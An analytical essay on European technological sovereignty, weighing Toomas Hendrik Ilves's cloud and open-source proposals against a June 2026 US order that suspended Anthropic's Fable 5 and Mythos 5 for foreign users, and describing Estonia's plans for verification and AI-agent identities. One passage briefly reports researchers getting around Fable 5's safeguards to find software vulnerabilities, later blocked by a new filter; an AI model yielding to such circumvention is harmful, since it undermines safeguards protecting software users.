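### What the cloud companies would gain

Ilves wants to "Europeanize" the hyperscalers, the large US cloud companies. They would keep European customers' data in Europe, do research there and follow EU security rules. In return, the EU would give them full market access and protect that access from trade disputes. This protection had some value in April 2025, when the EU was considering how to respond to American tariffs and US digital services were an obvious target. Ilves argues that this bargain would turn a dependency into domestic capacity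 without cutting Europe off from the best tools.

The hyperscalers already sell to most of the European market, however, so the EU has little left to offer. The main exception would come from the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026 and Parliament and the member states must still approve. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a four-level framework for judging how sovereign and secure a cloud or AI system is. The aim is to ensure that no supplier can switch off sensitive public services.

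Nolan says only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, leaving the other 90% open to all suppliers. The proposal also aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, the same period the Commission announced more than a year earlier. It is part of a wider package for which the Commission estimates €422 billion of investment over a decade but has not settled who will pay.

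If the proposal becomes law, Ilves's "full market access" would matter mainly for that most sensitive tenth, where governments have the best reason to keep foreign suppliers out. He doesn't say whether he would make an exception for it.

### The American order of June 2026

Nine days after the Commission's proposal, the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw an American AI service. Two statements from the developer, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), give this sequence:

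- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for cyber defence.
- **12 June:** The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.
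- **26 June:** The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, while access to Mythos 5 remained restricted to selected organisations.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique.

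None of Ilves's three conditions would have kept the models available. The order restricted who could use them, regardless of where the data was stored. A Finnish hospital with all its records in Helsinki would still have lost access to the model. Storing data locally does make it easier to switch suppliers, so that condition has some value, but only after access has been lost.

The order would have cut off a research site in Europe too, because it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. German engineers in a Munich laboratory couldn't have used the models they were working on. Over many years, such a laboratory might still train people who go on to build European systems.

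EU security rules couldn't have overridden the order, because an American company has to obey American law, but they could require suppliers and customers to prepare for one. A bank whose software can switch between models could have moved to an older Anthropic model the same evening, losing some quality but keeping the service. Ilves's bargain would be better if his conditions included a tested fallback.

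The promise of market access would not have helped either, because it protects American companies from European retaliation but does not protect European customers from American decisions. Only the US government could promise such protection, but Ilves proposes a deal with companies. According to The Decoder, a Commission spokesman asked after the order that emergency measures not discriminate against partners, but the request does not guarantee that they won't.

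The order was only a partial test of the bargain, because it concerned AI models, not cloud hosting. Fable 5 disappeared from the hyperscalers' platforms, but their data centres kept working. In *Dependence Day?*, a note published three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council considers a large or lasting cut-off of cloud hosting unlikely. It still calls the risk concrete and recalls that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order.

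Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disputes the claim by many European politicians that the episode was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He points to reports that the US government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. In his view, officials then turned to export controls, which apply to foreigners, because they had no other quick legal means. His account of the motive is persuasive and suggests that such orders may be rarer than Europeans feared, though the hospital in Helsinki still loses its model whatever the motive.

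Ilves is not known to have commented on the order, though he may have done so in an interview or on social media. It's therefore unclear whether he would still offer the hyperscalers the same terms.

### The case for European suppliers

The EuroStack Industry Initiative wants Europe to rely on its own technology companies and favours public contracts that help them grow. Like Ilves's plan for compute, its approach would have governments create steady demand, but EuroStack would reserve more of that demand for European firms. Events in June strengthened its argument, because a European supplier without an American parent company is less exposed to orders from Washington. Cristina Caffarra, who heads the initiative, called the Commission's June package "very feeble", according to Nolan. She argued that American pressure had led the Commission to weaken its earlier plans for buying European.

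Some American products are easier to replace with European ones than others. The European Parliament has switched from Google to the French search engine Qwant, which is a fairly easy change. Replacing Fable 5 would be much harder, because Europe's leading AI developer, the French company Mistral, lags behind its American competitors. Christakis warns that Europe would weaken its cyber defences if it gave up the best models for finding security flaws.

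European ownership wouldn't remove every dependence, because the gigafactories will probably run on American chips. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, mentions letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. But a chip already in a European data centre normally keeps working after an export ban, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, tried to take a middle position when she presented the package. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, she says that technological sovereignty "does not mean protectionism" but that Europe should avoid depending on single dominant suppliers. Ilves's bargain is reasonable for ordinary office software or a museum's website, where a short interruption would do limited harm. EuroStack has the better argument for services a country can't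 do without, provided a European supplier can do the job.

### Open source as the challenger's strategy

Ilves's proposal on open source would have helped more in June than his proposed bargain with the US cloud companies. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on its own machines, even if the developer withdraws it.

Ilves calls open source a natural choice for an "underdog challenger" and criticises the AI Continent Action Plan for saying little about it. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised the industry in January 2025 with a free, downloadable model that nearly matched the best American ones. He believes China has embraced openness to compete with the United States, and he wants the EU to strengthen its open-source requirements and funding.

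The strategy makes sense for a company that is behind. Such a company can't charge much for the second-best model, but if it gives the model away, other developers build products on it and the leader has to compete with a free alternative. Someone still has to pay for the training, and Ilves doesn't say how much the EU should spend.

He also claims that collaboration produces models that are better, cheaper and less likely to lock customers in. The claim that they are better is the weakest of the three. Thousands of programmers can correct open-source software line by line, but an open-weight model is mostly a huge file of numbers that one company produced in training. Outsiders can adapt it but usually can't reproduce it, because they lack the training data. The best models so far have also been closed. Europeans were alarmed in June because they had no equal substitute for two closed models.

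Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. A company could use such a model instead of Mythos 5 for routine security checks, but not for the hardest tasks that Mythos 5 was built for.

Relying on Chinese open-weight models would replace one dependence with another. The new dependence would be milder in one respect, because neither Beijing nor the developer can remotely delete a copy on a European server. But the copy becomes outdated, and the developer may not publish the next version. A model may also contain political censorship or hidden flaws from its training. Ilves writes that many democracies find China's approach to governance unpalatable. Downloading Chinese models can keep a service running, but Europe would still need to build its own models to have a say in how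 they develop.

He wants Europe to build them with partners instead of becoming a "Fortress Europe". It would invest in open AI with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and others under common rules. He was advising Ukraine's government when he wrote this, so he had a professional interest in one of the partners. The idea gained support in June because the order had treated Canadians and Japanese the same as Europeans. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Wachter also preferred alliances to a race against the United States.

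Shared funding would spread the cost of training large models, but the partners would have to agree on who hosts the computers and who may use them in a shortage. Britain, Japan and South Korea also belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supplies, so they are unlikely to join a project directed against Washington. Ilves wants to keep American companies in Europe as well, so he isn't proposing such a project.

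## What sovereignty can mean for a small state

Estonia has 1.3 million people and will always rely on foreign technology, so it needs a kind of sovereignty that doesn't depend on ownership. In their 2020 article, *The Technological Sovereignty Dilemma*, Ilves and Anna-Maria Osula argue that a state can safely use a system it doesn't own if it can continuously check for itself what the system is doing. Such checks are a good defence against spying and tampering, but they don't help much when a supplier switches the system off. Ilves's later work, which draws on the war in Ukraine, partly addresses that problem.

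### The dilemma

Digital markets are global, but each government is still responsible for security and law at home. Ilves and Osula observe that countries increasingly depend on digital technology, most of which comes from a few large companies, often with no domestic alternative. Those companies also answer to foreign governments. Under the US CLOUD Act, American investigators can demand data from an American company wherever its servers are.

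Governments used to get some control by inspecting a product before buying it. Ilves and Osula describe two changes that make inspection less useful. Software now runs physical things such as car brakes and door locks, and companies increasingly sell a continuing service instead of a finished product. An update can change the device or the service overnight.

A government can respond by shutting out foreign suppliers, making them keep data in the country or paying for domestic substitutes. Ilves and Osula cite estimates that existing and proposed rules on keeping data at home would cost 1% of world GDP. The estimates come from ECIPE, a think tank that favours free trade, so they may be on the high side. Ilves and Osula expect slower adoption to cost even more, because the technology industry is only 4–8% of most economies, while every other industry gains from using its products. The dilemma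 is that a state has to give up either control or much of the benefit. They illustrate it with three technologies:

| Technology | What governments feared | What keeping foreign suppliers out would cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5G mobile networks | China could exploit Huawei's constant access to the network for updates | Little competition between the two main remaining suppliers, and the replacement of older Huawei equipment |
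| Cloud computing | US authorities could demand European data | Even slower adoption in Europe, which already lagged behind the US |
| AI | Nobody can fully inspect a model, and its behaviour may change | Possibly years of industrial progress |

### Checking a system that someone else built

Ilves and Osula want governments to judge technology by how it behaves rather than where it comes from. Ordinary security checks aren't good enough for that. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, costs $15,000–30,000 and covers only the version they attack. A full audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and other countries may demand their own audits. The buyer also still has to trust the auditor.

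Autonomy by design would replace these occasional checks with three functions that run continuously. Suppose Estonia's health ministry stores patient records in an American company's cloud:

1. Data and process integrity at scale: software computes a short digital fingerprint of every record and program, and keeps the fingerprints in a ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite. It also logs each step the system takes. If someone changes a patient's blood type without permission, the fingerprint no longer matches and the ministry gets an alert.
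2. Automated testing: when the company issues an update, the ministry runs it on a copy of the system first. Programs attack the copy and look for wrong settings, and the update goes live only if it passes.
3. Transparency: Estonia's cyber security agency receives the proofs and test results in a form its own software can check, so it doesn't have to take the company's word for them.

This would work well against tampering. It is weaker against copying, because a company can hand records to American investigators without altering them, and the fingerprints will still match. Ilves and Osula expect the log to reveal such access, but the log has to be complete, and the company controls the machines it runs on. Encrypting stored records with keys that only the ministry holds would protect them better.

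With AI, the integrity check can prove that a ministry is running the same model it tested, but not that the model will treat the next patient correctly.

Ilves and Osula were too optimistic about automated testing when they wrote that automated testers outperformed human teams in a 2016 DARPA contest. The machines in that contest competed against each other, and the winner then came last in a competition against human teams. But Ilves and Osula were right about where the technology was going. AI models now find software flaws so well that the US government briefly restricted two of them in June 2026. This creates a new problem for a small state, because its best tool for checking foreign technology may itself be a foreign model.

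Both authors worked for Guardtime, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. According to Guardtime's *Technological Sovereignty and the Modern State*, the article was inspired by the company's work on cloud, 5G and AI security but isn't about any specific product. One of the article's examples, the tamper-proof audit trail in Estonia's health system, is a Guardtime project. To their credit, they ask governments to specify what a system must be able to prove rather than mandate blockchain or any other technology.

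### When the supplier leaves

Verification can show that a service works as promised, but it can't make the supplier keep providing it. Ilves and Osula concede in a footnote that their measures don't address reliability or the industrial cost of long-term dependence on foreign suppliers. This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. When the American order took Anthropic's two models offline, nobody had tampered with anything, so a perfect audit trail would have recorded an orderly shutdown without preventing it.

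Verification is also less useful to a customer who can't leave. If the health ministry catches its cloud provider breaking the rules but needs three years to move the records elsewhere, the provider has little reason to worry. This matters more for Estonia than for Germany, because Estonia's whole government is a small customer for a company like Amazon.

Several later writers therefore focus on the ability to switch suppliers. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, recommends "managed interdependence". A country would map what it depends on at each level, from minerals and energy to AI models, then use a wider range of suppliers and require systems to be interoperable and portable. Eaves (2025), in *The Path to a Sovereign Tech Stack*, argues for a "commodified" stack, in which replacing one company's cloud service with another's would be about as easy as changing electricity suppliers.

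One proposal, from an essay in the Estonian-Canadian newspaper Eesti Elu, is to keep sovereignty "thin and targeted" and build "thick autonomy". The state would insist on control where law enforcement, national security or constitutional legitimacy require it, and elsewhere aim for resilience and a choice of partners. Autonomy by design fits all three approaches, because a state that can verify a new supplier quickly has more suppliers to choose from.

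### The lesson from Ukraine

By 2025 Ilves himself was putting more weight on speed of response. In his interview with Pearce, he says Ukraine's resilience at the start of the full-scale war came from acting quickly when something unforeseen happened, not from the standard list of redundancy, certification and assurance. By his account, Ukraine moved almost all the workings of government into the cloud within weeks, launched new services just as fast, and made this agility its "superpower".

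In 2020 he wanted better assurance, and five years later he played it down. The two views are compatible, because a government that has to move its registers in a week has no time for a long audit and would benefit from a host whose systems it can check automatically. But he overstates the contrast between agility and the standard list, since a second copy of the registers in another country is a form of redundancy. Ukraine's speed also depended on its existing digital records, its good engineers, and a legal change its parliament had made days before the invasion to allow government data to go abroad.

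Ukraine also needed companies willing to take its data, and Amazon and Microsoft agreed to. The main danger was Russian missiles, and data centres abroad were safe from them. If the danger is an order from Washington, moving everything to an American cloud makes it worse. The lesson for the rest of Europe is to be able to move data in any direction, which requires standard data formats, recent backups outside the supplier's control and a second supplier that has already rehearsed the move.

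Ilves was advising Ukraine's government when he gave this account, and one country's success is limited evidence. But Estonia has had a similar experience. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the foreign-made chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which a security certification had missed. Estonia limited the damage and kept the system going because it could switch the cards to a different encryption method, mostly through remote updates.

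That ability is hard to write into a contract. Ilves recalls that when Estonian officials worked on their government app with the team that had built Ukraine's, the Ukrainians would come back with the agreed work done while the Estonians were, figuratively speaking, still editing the meeting notes.

### Which parts a state should own

*The Agentic State* contains the clearest later indication of what Ilves thinks a state must own. In the May 2025 version, Ilves and colleagues divide government technology into three layers and recommend a different arrangement for each:

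- Computing power: governments should rent it on the market, under contracts that guarantee the quality of service and allow them to move.
- Shared building blocks, such as digital identity, secure messaging and payments: governments should develop them together with companies or open-source groups.
- The "sovereign governance layer": the state should own the part that contains legal rules in machine-readable form, the register of AI agents, audits, appeals and the switches for shutting agents down.

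This division is sensible for a small country because the governance layer costs little compared with data centres and determines what is legally binding. But that layer also needs computing power. If Estonia rented all of its computing power from one company and lost access, its register and appeals system would go down along with the agents they govern. Ilves and his colleagues recognise that portability is important but list how to guarantee it as an open question.

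One of their smaller proposals, a "model router," would choose the best AI model for each task and record its cost and energy use. They suggest it to keep the service fast and cheap, but a ministry that switches models every day would also cope better if one became unavailable.

The October 2025 edition covers the governance of agents in more detail. It keeps safeguards from the May version, such as human oversight. According to the online summary *Vision Paper*, these safeguards also include an official responsible for each agent's actions. Ilves and his colleagues also want each agent to leave a cryptographic audit trail, and they want security software to monitor agents' behavior and isolate any that an attacker has taken over. Much of this extends autonomy by design from 5G equipment to AI agents.

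Ilves and his co-authors also warn that governments that delay may end up with systems others designed for commercial purposes. That is a fair argument for starting small experiments early but a poor one for signing large contracts early, since a government may then be unable to leave its first supplier.

The organisers of Ilves's talk in Copenhagen in May 2026 advertised it as addressing Europe's urgent need for resilience and "strategic autonomy", a phrase he may not have used himself.

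### AI agents in Estonia

Estonia has begun to build some of what the white paper recommends. The state agency RIA, where Ilves once ran international relations, describes in *Reason Reserve / Aruait* a project that will let business software deal with government systems automatically and in real time. The project builds on Estonia's existing infrastructure, including electronic identity, the X-tee data exchange system and Pääsuke, a service that manages who may represent whom. An accounting program might then file a company's tax return without anyone opening a website.

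Once software can act for people, the state has to know whose software it is. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal said Estonia could become the first country to give AI agents official digital identities, according to *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The week before, the advisory board of Eesti.ai had agreed to go ahead.

Ilves and colleagues had recommended something very similar in a paper a year earlier. They wanted each agent to carry a signed identity and a token showing whom it acts for, on which tasks and for how long. Ott Velsberg contributed to the paper, so the idea was already familiar inside the government. The Estonian government and its advisers made the decision four months before Ilves took up his role at Eesti.ai.

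These identities would matter for sovereignty because many of the agents will be foreign. In Defense One's *Why Ukraine and Estonia are embracing government by AI* (2025), Ilves describes people using public services through the agent on their own smartphone instead of a website. That agent will often be an American product. Estonia can't fully inspect the model inside it, but it could let the agent look up a tax balance, forbid it to sell the owner's car, and cancel its identity if it misbehaved. This would give the state control over a product it doesn't own. But Estonia couldn't restore an agent that the supplier had withdrawn, so it would need to keep the website working too.

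It would also have to test foreign AI tools before officials rely on them. Ilves and Osula complain that every country repeats the same audits, and the complaint also applies to ministries. One central assessment could serve every ministry and town council, as long as the assessors repeat it after major updates to a tool.

Some of the tests would have to be in Estonian, because a model that does well in English may misread an Estonian question about parental benefit. Foreign suppliers have little commercial reason to look for mistakes in a language with about a million speakers, so Estonia will probably have to collect the texts and test questions itself. It could use them to improve a foreign model now and to adapt an open-weight model as a replacement if the supplier left.

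The replacement would need computers to run on. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so Estonia could keep a small reserve at home and share larger machines with its neighbours. The reserve would often stand idle, and Ilves and his colleagues want governments to rent computing power partly to avoid half-idle hardware. Some idle hardware is probably worth the money for health records and benefit payments.
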